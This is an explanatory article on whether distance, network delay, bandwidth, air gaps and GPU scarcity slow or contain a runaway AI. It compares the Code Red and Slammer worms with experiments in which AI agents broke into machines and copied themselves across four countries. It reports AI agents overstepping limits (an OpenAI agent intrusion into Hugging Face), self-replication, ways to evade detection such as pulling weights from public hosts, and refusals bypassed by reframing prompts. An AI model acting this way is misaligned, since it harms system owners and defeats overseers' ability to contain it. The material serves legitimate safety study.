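# Do distance, network delay and isolation slow or contain a misbehaving AI system?

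## Delay, bandwidth and physical reach

A runaway AI system is one that keeps acting, spreading or acquiring resources against the wishes of those responsible for it. It runs on machines that sit in buildings in particular countries and are joined by links of limited speed. The core of a modern AI model is a file of numbers called its weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware, which engineers call running inference. Some people expect geography to help because a system in one data centre should need time to reach another, and somebody should be able to cut the cable or the power first. How much geography helps depends on the particular obstacle.

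Friction here means any physical, technical or legal fact that makes an action across distance slower, more expensive or impossible. Five frictions matter most.

Latency is the time a message takes to cross a network. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. A "fast connection" can mean low latency or high bandwidth, and a link can have one without the other. For example, a ship full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a latency of weeks.

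An air gap means that a computer system has no network link to the outside, so messages can get in or out only through what people carry.

A large model can also run only on machines whose graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, have enough memory to hold its weights. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that few internet-facing servers have such GPUs. In their experiments, AI agents broke into machines and installed working copies of a model there. They think finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck for anything similar outside experiments.

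Unlike the other barriers, legal borders delay officials rather than data. A court order or police search has force only within one jurisdiction, and the authorities must ask for cooperation beyond it. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If a Chinese company's model had done the same, the network traffic would have been no different, but Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, "This would be an international crisis."

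### How fast a message can travel

Long-distance traffic travels as light through glass fibre, at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. O'Reilly's *Primer on Latency and Bandwidth* uses the round figure of 200,000 km a second, and *its time to learn about latency* (Brodsky, 2025) gives roughly 203,000. At 200,000 km a second, a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. The round-trip time, which covers both the message and the reply, is then 10 milliseconds. A round trip takes 56 milliseconds between New York and London and 160 between New York and Sydney. The greatest distance between two places on Earth is about 20,000 km, which makes the round trip 200 milliseconds.

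Real networks are slower because cables do not follow the shortest path and every router on the way adds a little delay. O'Reilly gives 200 to 300 milliseconds for the New York–Sydney round trip. As a rule of thumb, *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) estimates delay as 2.1 times the straight-line distance, divided by the speed of light in fibre. Much of the excess arises because internet providers choose cheap routes over short ones. The paper also reports that some fibre owners add spools of fibre to a link so that they can sell different grades of service.

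Spending on infrastructure can remove part of this excess. Bozkurt and colleagues estimated that joining the 120 largest population centres in the United States by the shortest existing fibre routes would reduce the factor of 2.1 to about 1.3, at a cost of about $190 million over five years. *cISP* (2018), a design for a low-delay internet provider, would reduce delay further by sending urgent traffic by microwave between towers, since radio waves in air travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. Typical internet delays in these measurements were about three times the physical minimum, so neither an attacker nor a defender could reduce them by more than roughly a factor of three.

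### How long a transfer takes

Distance is only part of the time a transfer takes. O'Reilly separates propagation delay, which depends on how far the signal travels, from transmission delay, which depends on how much data there is and how quickly the link accepts it. Together they give a usable estimate:

time ≈ round-trip time + size ÷ bandwidth

The first term is the time for a request to go out and the start of the answer to come back. The second is the time for the rest of the data to arrive, calculated from the bandwidth of the slowest link on the path. Real transfers usually take somewhat longer because the estimate ignores busy routers, slow disks and the extra round trips that secure connections need at the start.

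A runaway system might send a one-kilobyte command, enough for a few lines of instructions, or a 119-gigabyte set of weights, the size of the largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy. At eight bits to the byte, the command is 8,000 bits and the weights are 952 billion. A link of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second transmits the command in 8 millionths of a second and the weights in 952 seconds, about 16 minutes. The table adds the round-trip time for a nearby machine and for one on the far side of the Earth.

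| What is sent | Bandwidth | Nearby machine (1 ms round trip) | Far side of the Earth (200 ms round trip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB command | 1 Gbit/s | 1 ms | 200 ms |
| 119 GB of weights | 100 Mbit/s | 2 h 39 min | 2 h 39 min |
| 119 GB of weights | 1 Gbit/s | 15 min 52 s | 15 min 52 s |
| 119 GB of weights | 10 Gbit/s | 95.2 s | 95.4 s |

Distance makes the command take 200 times longer but barely changes the time needed to transfer the weights. On the 1-gigabit link, moving the destination from the next building to the opposite side of the planet adds a fifth of a second to a 16-minute transfer. With a 200-millisecond round trip on that link, the latency and bandwidth terms of the formula are equal for a 25-megabyte file. Transfer time depends mainly on latency for much smaller files and on bandwidth for much larger ones.

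Bandwidth, unlike latency, is not close to a physical limit. Owners of a busy route can lay more fibre or install better equipment at the ends of the fibre they have. According to O'Reilly, such equipment upgrades supplied more than half of the capacity added to trans-Pacific cables between 2007 and 2011. Bandwidth is most limited at the edges of the network. At the worldwide average connection speed of late 2015, 5.1 megabits per second, the 119-gigabyte file would have needed more than two days. Home connections have improved since, and a system looking for machines with large GPUs would mostly find them in data centres, where links are good.

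### Machine time and human time

During the 200 milliseconds of a round trip to the far side of the Earth, a language model can write many tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an output speed of 103 tokens per second for that model, one of the strongest publicly available in November 2026. That is about 10 milliseconds per token, or some 20 tokens per round trip. At the fast end, EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports a single session running at about 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 170 tokens per round trip.

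Network delay is a small handicap for most work, because models used as agents spend far longer working out what to do than waiting for a network. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 took nearly four minutes to begin an answer and averaged 44 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' test suite. If such a task required a hundred commands to a machine on the far side of the Earth, each sent only after the reply to the previous one, the distance would add 20 seconds, less than 1% of the total. Delay matters much more when a single model runs split between distant machines, because the machines have to exchange results for every token and the delay recurs each time.

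People notice lag on a screen after 100 to 200 milliseconds, but they can take weeks to notice an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025 the median intruder spent 14 days inside a network before anyone detected it, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. These were overwhelmingly intrusions by people, and a company watching its own AI models ought to do better. The one prominent case so far is not very encouraging, since OpenAI says its agents reached the internet on July 8, 2026 and containment began twelve days later, on July 20.

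Attackers have been removing human delays from their operations. Often one criminal group breaks in and another exploits the access. Kutscher reports that the median time for this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Ordinary distance gives defenders almost no noticeable extra time when detection takes two weeks. In those 14 days, a 1-gigabit-per-second link could carry the 119-gigabyte file more than 1,200 times. Even the full process that Air and colleagues observed, including the break-in, transfer and installation, took only 30 to 60 minutes per copy.

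### Slowing, containing, and two ways to reach further

An obstacle slows a runaway AI system if the system can still complete an action but takes longer to do it. It contains the system if some machine or kind of action stays out of reach no matter how much time passes. People who say that a system "couldn't get far" may mean either, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. As long as a network link exists, delay and limited bandwidth only slow the system. An air gap can contain it, and so can a lack of machines able to run the model, but these barriers may fail once somebody carries a drive across the gap or rents a GPU.

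Slowing a system can still lead to containment if defenders act before it finishes. A detection process that takes two weeks would finish in time to interrupt a two-month transfer, but not a 16-minute one. The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders act as well as on its length.

The effect of distance and network limits also depends on how the system extends its reach. One way is to copy its weights to another machine and start a second model there, which requires bandwidth for the weights and a destination with the right hardware. Once the copy is running, it no longer needs the original or a link to it, so cutting the link doesn't stop it. Defenders then have to find every copy, which is why Air and colleagues write that a self-spreading agent "cannot be contained at a single point".

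The other way is to act remotely. The weights stay where they are, and the system sends small commands to machines elsewhere, which need no GPUs. The relevant constraint is latency, which is usually trivial. OpenAI reports that during the July 2026 intrusion the agents left a script on Hugging Face's machines that fetched a file of new commands every five seconds. That interval is 25 times as long as the fibre round trip to the far side of the Earth. Unlike with a system that spreads, shutting down the model at its source ends its control over all the other machines. Scripts it has already planted may keep running, but without a model to direct them.

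How easily an agent can copy itself depends partly on who holds its model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agent built on one can copy itself using files that are already public. The strongest commercial models run on their developers' servers, and users never receive the weights. An agent built on such a model would first have to exfiltrate the weights, or move them out of the network meant to hold them. In experiments with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Air and colleagues had the agents install an open-weight model in place of their own. For the most capable systems, acting remotely is currently easier than copying themselves, and the constraints on copying (bandwidth and scarce hardware) do little to hinder remote action.

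### Four questions for every case

Worms, experiments and real incidents are better evidence than a formula, but they differ so much that comparing them requires care. The same four questions apply to every case.

1. What did the friction limit? It might be the delay per message, the data moved per hour, the number of machines within reach or the number able to run a model. A cap on outgoing data, for instance, limits the theft of weights and hardly touches a system that sends one-kilobyte commands.

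2. By how much? A tenfold slowdown is decisive if it turns a day into ten days and irrelevant if it turns a tenth of a second into one second. The useful comparison is with the time defenders needed to notice and respond.

3. Could money or time get round it? Nobody can buy a round trip shorter than light allows, but a program placed next to its target avoids most of the trips. Scarce hardware is often a matter of price: the two GPUs that ran the 119-gigabyte model rent for $5 to $8 an hour, by Air and colleagues' figures.

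4. Did it slow the defenders too? A shutdown command crosses the same fibre as an attacker's command and takes just as long. An air gap that keeps intruders out also keeps out software repairs and remote monitoring. Legal borders may be the worst bargain of the five, since they hold up the investigators and let the software through.

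## Code Red and Slammer: how fast a worm can cross the internet

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help. Researchers measured the spread of two worms, Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003, by recording traffic to large blocks of unused internet addresses. One of these blocks made up 1/256 of the whole address space. There is no legitimate reason to send traffic to unused addresses, so a machine that keeps doing so is probably infected with a worm.

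Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. An early version had circulated since July 12, 2001, but a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses, so it infected few machines. A corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on July 19. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports 359,104 infected machines by midnight. Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Microsoft had already published fixes for both flaws, but many owners had not installed them.

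### Waiting for replies, or not

Both worms looked for victims by trying internet addresses at random. They differed in what happened after each try.

Code Red used TCP, the protocol that carries web traffic, which requires two machines to agree to connect before data can flow. Each copy of the worm ran 99 parallel threads, and each thread tried one address at a time. After sending a connection request, a thread had to wait until a reply came or the operating system gave up. Moore, Paxson and colleagues call such a worm latency-limited because its speed depends on how long it waits, so more bandwidth would have made little difference.

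Code Red's slowness had little to do with distance. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports roughly 11 probes per second from an infected machine, a probe being one message sent to a random address. The machine ran 99 threads, so each thread sent about one probe every nine seconds, while a round trip to the far side of the Earth takes a fraction of a second. The threads must have spent most of their time waiting for addresses that never answered, usually because no machine was there. Code Red would therefore have been about as slow if every computer had been in the same city.

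Slammer used UDP, a protocol that lets a machine send data without first setting up a connection. The worm was 376 bytes long and fit in a single 404-byte packet, including the addressing information. One packet was enough to take over a vulnerable machine, so each copy could send packets continuously without waiting for replies. Slammer was therefore bandwidth-limited, meaning it spread as fast as infected machines and their links could transmit. A link of 100 megabits per second can carry about 30,900 of these packets per second. Moore and colleagues measured rates as high as 26,000 packets per second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

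| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 4 KB | 404 bytes |
| Probes per second from one machine | about 11 | about 4,000 |
| Machines infected | 359,104 | at least 75,000 |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| What limited the speed | waiting for replies | link capacity |

Network delay slowed Code Red largely because of how the worm was programmed. A TCP worm could also send its requests at full speed and handle any replies separately, according to the Slammer analysis. This would require more difficult code, but not a faster network.

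### The logistic model

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described Code Red's growth with an equation that epidemiologists also use for infectious diseases. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and let *K* be the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. Then the share grows at the rate

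da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The factor *a* is there because more infected machines send more probes. The factor (1 − *a*) is there because a growing share of those probes reach machines that already have the worm. Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest when half of the vulnerable machines are infected, and slow again near the end. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

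where *T* is the time at which the worm reaches the halfway point.

For a worm that guesses addresses at random, *K* is the probe rate multiplied by the chance that a probe hits a vulnerable machine, with no term for distance. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, gives that chance as the number of vulnerable machines divided by 2^32, the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, about one probe in 12,000 finds a target.

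The Code Red study fitted the July 19 outbreak with 360,000 vulnerable machines, a *K* of 1.6 per hour and a halfway point at 16:00 UTC. To see what the model implies at 10% infection, take the 36,000 infected machines, multiply by 1.6 and then by the 0.9 of targets still available. The result is 51,840 new infections an hour, or 864 a minute. The same calculation for other points on the curve gives:

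| Share infected | Machines infected | Time (UTC) | New infections per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,600 | 13:08 | 95 |
| 10% | 36,000 | 14:38 | 864 |
| 50% | 180,000 | 16:00 | 2,400 |
| 90% | 324,000 | 17:22 | 864 |
| 99% | 356,400 | 18:52 | 95 |

The researchers measured a peak of just over 2,000 new infections per minute, close to the model's 2,400. They lost one of their data sources at about the time of the peak, which may have lowered the count. The match is worse when *K* is calculated from the observed probe rate, because eleven probes a second would give 3.3 victims per hour, twice the fitted value. One likely reason is that a computer repeats a connection request when it gets no reply, so several of those probes probably went to the same address.

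Under the logistic model, the published doubling times also need a small correction. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each copy of Slammer initially infected about 7 machines per minute and gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one. But that is about 60 seconds divided by 7, the average time one copy needs to find one victim. The infected population doubles sooner because new victims start spreading the worm immediately. In the model, the early doubling time is 0.69 ÷ *K*, or 5.9 seconds for Slammer. Code Red's published 37 minutes also appears to be 1 ÷ *K*, and its doubling time in the model is 26 minutes. With both figures corrected, Slammer still grew about 260 times as fast as Code Red.

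### What ended the growth

By the evening of July 19, Code Red had found most of the machines it could infect, and at midnight UTC it stopped spreading because its author had programmed it to. When it started again on August 1, *K* was only about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues attribute the drop to owners who had repaired their machines in the meantime.

Network capacity limited Slammer's spread before it ran out of vulnerable machines. A logistic model of the worm can start from one infected machine, with 75,000 vulnerable machines and 7 new victims per copy per minute. In that model, the worm reaches half of the machines after 96 seconds and 90% after 115 seconds. The real worm followed the model closely at first, but then its total probe rate abruptly levelled off. If all 75,000 machines had kept sending 4,000 packets a second, together they would have sent 300 million a second. The measured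 peak, after about three minutes, was just over 55 million. Copies of the worm were competing for the same links, and some networks had failed under the load.

Limited bandwidth therefore delayed Slammer's spread to 90% of vulnerable machines by at most about eight minutes. The monitors could not record exactly when each machine became infected, so the true delay may be shorter. The congestion also disrupted other users. Many sites lost their internet connections, airlines cancelled flights, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. Administrators trying to fix machines over the same links would have had the same trouble.

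Network operators reacted quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many had configured their equipment to discard traffic addressed to the port that Slammer used. A port is a number that tells a computer which program a message is for. Luckily, little important traffic used that port. The filters relieved the congestion but came far too late to limit the infection, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine.

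Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, sending 10 probes per second, to find how quickly defenders would have to respond to keep it below 1% of vulnerable machines for a day. If every network took part, defenders had 20 minutes to start blocking the addresses of infected machines, or two hours to start blocking packets with the worm's content. At 1,000 probes per second, the two-hour limit for content blocking fell to about two minutes. Slammer left even less time, passing 1% after 57 seconds in the logistic example.

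Reacting quickly would not have been enough either, because some networks would not have taken part. In one simulation, only the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, which covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines. However quickly those providers reacted, a worm sending 100 probes per second still reached at least 18% of its targets, because a few unfiltered paths were enough and it had plenty of time to find them.

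### Whether distance mattered

The most direct test of whether distance slowed Slammer would be to plot the time of each infection against its distance from the starting point. Nobody can do this, because nobody found the first infected machine. Indirect evidence suggests that distance had a tiny effect.

*The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) estimated delays across the internet from more than 182 million measurements made in February 2004. The average one-way trip took 103 milliseconds. A copy of Slammer needed about 8.5 seconds to find a victim, so adding the delay to the growth equation lowers the worm's growth rate by only 1.2%. If packets had arrived instantly, Slammer would have reached the halfway point about one second earlier.

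The model fit the worm's early growth well, which is further evidence that distance made little difference. In the model, an infected machine in Seoul finds victims just as quickly as one in Chicago, wherever those victims are. If distance had mattered much, the model should have missed that growth.

Slammer was 260 times faster than Code Red, but the two worms' victims were in much the same places, presumably because that was where the computers were. The United States had 44% of Code Red's victims and 43% of Slammer's, South Korea had 11% and 12%, and Australia had 2.4% of both. Moore and Shannon concluded from Code Red that "physical and geographical boundaries are meaningless" against such an attack.

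Location still affected what people did, though. The number of machines spreading Code Red in August rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell as office workers switched off their computers and went home. Location affected repairs even more. By August 14, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom, 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues found a similar gap between English-speaking and other countries generally, and called for better communication of warnings. Geography seems to have delayed defenders by weeks while hardly slowing the worm.

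Network boundaries were a bigger obstacle than distance. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in August 2001, sent seven out of eight probes to addresses numerically close to the infected machine's own. Machines with similar addresses often belong to the same organisation and run the same software. Once the worm had infected one machine behind a firewall, it could attack neighbouring machines from the inside.

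### What changes when the program is an AI model

An AI model copying itself would have a much smaller *K* than Slammer. The 119-gigabyte file from the transfer example is about 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet. Air and colleagues observed copies taking 30 to 60 minutes each, which is closer to Code Red's pace.

There would also be far fewer targets. Code Red needed no special processor and, because it ran entirely in memory, no disk space. Many of the machines it infected were home and office computers whose owners probably did not know they were running a web server. If only 1,000 vulnerable machines on the internet had enough GPU memory for a large model, a program guessing addresses at Code Red's 11 probes per second would take four and a half days on average to find the first one. At Slammer's 4,000 probes per second, it would take 18 minutes. A capable agent would probably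 search more cleverly than by guessing, and it might find a second way in after owners had repaired the first flaw, which neither worm could do.

These limits apply only to copying the model. An AI system could also write and release an ordinary worm, and Slammer's speed is a fair guide to how fast that worm could spread.

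## An AI agent that copied itself across four countries

On May 7, 2026, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that a language model had broken into a computer and installed a working copy of itself there, which then did the same to the next machine. Within three hours, the chain ran from Canada through the United States and Finland to India. An AI agent self-replicates when it installs a working copy of a model and its software on another machine without human help. Earlier experiments gave the agent access to the destination in advance, but Palisade's agents had to break in.

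The four-country chain was one of more than 1,000 runs in the project, most of which took place inside single servers. The other runs are a better guide to how often the agents succeeded and where they failed.

### The test and the models

In the standard set-up, one GPU server hosted two containers, which are isolated environments that behave like separate computers. The first held the agent and a set of model weights. The second ran a web application with a planted weakness. Air and colleagues gave the agent the target's address and told it to take control of the machine and set up the model there. The agent had to find the weakness itself, and nobody helped it after the first prompt. Because the agents were told to replicate, the results measure their ability to do so but don't show whether a model would try it unasked.

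The researchers counted eight stages, four for the break-in and four for the copying. The break-in stages were finding the web application, obtaining a login, using it, and gaining full control of the machine. The copying stages were finding the weights, transferring them, starting the model on the target, and getting an answer from the new copy, which was required for a run to succeed.

Four of the ten models tested were Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases with open weights. They ran on the attacking machine and copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. A successful Claude run therefore left behind a working Qwen model rather than a second Claude.

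| Agent | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Took full control | Transferred the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 85 | 77 | 22 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 (33%) |
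| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Only nine months separate Opus 4, released in May 2025, from Opus 4.6. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are seven months apart.

The percentages leave out runs where the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate drops from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. Refusals are a weak barrier because the same models often complied when the prompt described the task as a hacking contest or a safety test, and because anyone who has a model's open weights can train the refusals away.

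The older commercial models had more trouble copying and starting the model than breaking in. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but transferred the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. GPT-5 transferred them in 20 runs but never got the model started. Much of the year's improvement came in the routine work of moving a 119-gigabyte file and installing the software to run it.

Both containers were on the same server, so distance cannot explain these failures. The size of the file may explain some of them. When a Qwen run failed during the copying phase, it was usually because the transfer exceeded a time limit or the agent reached the limit on how much text it could process at once.

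### Four machines in 2 hours 41 minutes

For the international run, Air and colleagues rented four machines from three cloud providers and used no containers. Qwen3.6-27B started on the machine in Canada. The other three machines each ran a web application with a different planted weakness. The researchers gave the first agent one prompt and did not intervene after that.

At each step the agent broke into another machine, transferred its weights and software, started the new copy, and gave it the original prompt. The new copy then attacked the next machine. The researchers ended the experiment after 2 hours 41 minutes, when three new copies were running, an average of about 54 minutes per copy.

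Air and colleagues published no breakdown of those 54 minutes, but the model's size allows a rough estimate. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights, which fill 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common format. Copying them takes 7 minutes over a link of 1 gigabit per second and 43 seconds over one of 10 gigabits per second. On the slower link, the transfer would account for 13% of the average step. The agent would have spent the rest breaking in, installing and starting the software, and checking that the copy worked.

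Latency would have mattered even less. Finland and India are roughly 6,000 km apart, and a round trip between them typically takes about 130 milliseconds. Distance would have added about 13 seconds to a hundred commands sent one after another.

A faster link could therefore have saved only a few minutes per copy, while a faster agent could have saved much more, until the transfer became the slowest step. Transferring this full model over a 1-gigabit link takes at least 7 minutes, however skilled the agent is.

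According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade found that the agent moved between countries as easily as between machines in one region, but warned of a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut it down. The experiment did not test how hard a shutdown would be, because the researchers controlled all four machines and could switch them off at any time.

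### From a chain to doubling

At 30 to 60 minutes per copy, ten doublings would take 5 to 10 hours and turn one agent into 1,024. This would require every copy, old and new, to find a suitable target and succeed every time. In the four-country run, each agent attacked only one machine, so three rounds produced three copies rather than the seven that doubling would have produced.

Failed attempts slow the growth considerably. Suppose that each copy makes one attempt per round and succeeds with probability *p*. The population then grows on average by a factor of 1 + *p* per round, and the number of rounds needed to reach 1,024 agents is

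rounds = ln(1,024) ÷ ln(1 + *p*)

The table applies this to the measured success rates, assuming that failures take as long as successes and that targets never run out.

| Success per attempt | Where the rate comes from | Rounds needed | Time at 30–60 minutes per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | perfect doubling | 10 | 5–10 hours |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B | 24 | 12–24 hours |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B, first target | 40 | 20–40 hours |
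| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B, third target | 119 | 2.5–5 days |

The last row comes from separate tests, each inside a single server, in which copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked second and third targets with different weaknesses. Excluding runs with a refusal, they succeeded in 9% of runs against the second target and 6% against the third, so a success rate measured on one target may not hold for the next.

Palisade also released a simulator. The Decoder reports that in it, an agent based on Claude Opus made 13,000 copies in twelve hours, given unlimited targets. Palisade called this an upper limit. The formula gives nearly the same total for an 81% success rate and 16 rounds of 45 minutes, so the simulator seems to treat every copy as if it were as capable as Opus 4.6. But the Opus agents installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19% of the time. If one Opus agent and all the Qwen copies keep replicating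 for 16 rounds, the expected total is about 65 copies.

All of these times are far longer than the seconds the Slammer worm took to double its population, but they are still short compared with the two weeks a typical intruder goes unnoticed.

### Would a real network notice?

The targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple weakness and none of the usual protections, such as a web firewall, limits on repeated requests, or software that watches for intruders. Each also kept a login for the whole machine in a place the web application could reach, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. Even so, Qwen3.6-27B failed to take control of 20 of its 48 targets.

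In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside specialists also objected that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, added that a model as large as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to feasibly copy itself. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

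Palisade's paper had already dealt with the point about traffic. Air and colleagues accept that large transfers, unusual GPU use, new model servers and network scanning could all give an agent away. They think detection would be hard in practice for four reasons:

- The agents used several transfer methods.
- They set up each copy differently.
- Engineers who work with AI models routinely move files of this size.
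- New copies appear faster than people usually respond.

The third reason is fairly convincing for servers with large GPUs, which the agent needs, because model downloads are ordinary there. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked out that the model was public and had the target download it from Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, instead of sending the weights from the attacking machine. Nobody had suggested this. A limit on outgoing data at the attacking machine would not have affected such a copy.

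The fourth reason is weaker because it compares the 30 to 60 minutes per copy with a median detection time of 10 days, which covers intrusions of every kind, including many designed to avoid detection. An automatic alarm could flag a 119-gigabyte transfer within minutes, but it would prevent the copy only if it also blocked the transfer or if somebody acted on it within the hour. The experiment did not test this, because no defenders took part.

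Palisade also argues that today's obstacles will not last, because hacking is one of AI agents' fastest-improving abilities. The Decoder notes that defenders can use the same agents to find and fix weaknesses.

### A worm that chooses its own attacks

A second experiment, published in June 2026, gave the AI many more machines and much more time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that used a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. Unlike Slammer and Code Red, the worm did not depend on a single flaw.

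The researchers set up an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and simulated devices such as internet-connected cameras. Every machine had at least one planted weakness. The worm began on one additional machine and ran for seven days without human help. It used an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The team repeated the experiment 15 times.

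On average the worm correctly identified a weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. In the longest chains, the copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also read public descriptions of flaws published after the model's training had ended and used those flaws to break into machines, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts.

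Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, multiplies the success rates of the stages and calculates that a single attack had about a 37% chance of succeeding. The worm reached a larger share of the network than that because other copies retried the machines on which an earlier copy had failed.

It also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of the network. Distance played no part in this, since all the machines were virtual ones in the same laboratory. Guan and colleagues attribute the pace to the hundreds of language model requests each target required. Five days gives an alert security team far more time to respond than Slammer did.

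The agent spread at a roughly constant rate of about three machines a day at first, then slowed as the easier targets ran out. If copies had multiplied freely, the rate should have risen as more of them joined the search. It may not have risen because all the copies relied on a shared pool of GPUs, so computing power did not grow in proportion to the number of copies. A network of 33 machines is also too small to show much exponential growth.

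The shared pool limits what the main experiment can prove. Five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU servers, but the worm could take one over without installing the language model on it. The researchers tested that installation separately on machines with real GPUs, and it worked in 69% of 32 attempts. They warn that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would have if it had to start from a single GPU.

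The worm faced no security software, and every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues describe as a worst case. The worm never had to search for a few weak machines among many well-protected ones. The team also left out features that would have helped it hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the study as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can avoid detection. The paper adds that patching, disconnecting infected machines and dividing a network into segments would still interrupt the worm's spread. Adding delay would be a poor substitute for these measures, because they work by putting machines out of the worm's reach.

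### The shortage of suitable machines

Researchers supplied the GPUs in both experiments, but an agent outside a test would have to find its own. Air and colleagues needed two 80-gigabyte GPUs for each copy of Qwen3.5-122B and one for each copy of the smaller Qwen models. They expect the search for suitable servers to be the main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and reported prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. The estimate is rough, since dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million. If a typical server holds eight GPUs, they would fill around two million servers, several times the number of machines that Code Red infected.

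Most large GPU servers should be hard to reach, however, because they tend to sit in data centres behind firewalls. They are also expensive, so their owners are unlikely to forget about them. The servers are usually busy, and a model that fills most of a GPU's memory would interfere with the owner's own work, so the owner would be likely to notice it.

The spread therefore depends on the share of servers that an agent could break into, and nobody has published a reliable figure. Suppose it were 1%, or 20,000 servers, each with its own internet address. A program guessing addresses at Code Red's pace would need more than five hours on average to find a vulnerable server, several times as long as making the copy. At Slammer's pace, it would need less than a minute. A shortage of vulnerable servers would severely limit the spread only if there were far fewer than 20,000, or if copies soon occupied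 them all.

An agent could break into fewer GPU servers by renting hardware. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost $1,000 to $2,000 an hour. The agent would need a source of money and a provider that did not close its account.

The other way is for copies to share a model. In the design of Guan and colleagues, a copy on a machine without a GPU sends its prompts to a model running on an infected GPU server. One server can support several copies, which can run on very modest machines. An ordinary connection is enough because the prompts and replies are short text. If a GPU server goes offline, the copies switch to another. If defenders cut off every GPU server the worm uses, the rest of the worm can no longer plan attacks, a weakness that full copies do not have.

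Later work by Anthropic researchers suggests that the need for large GPUs may be temporary. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether small models could spread between cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

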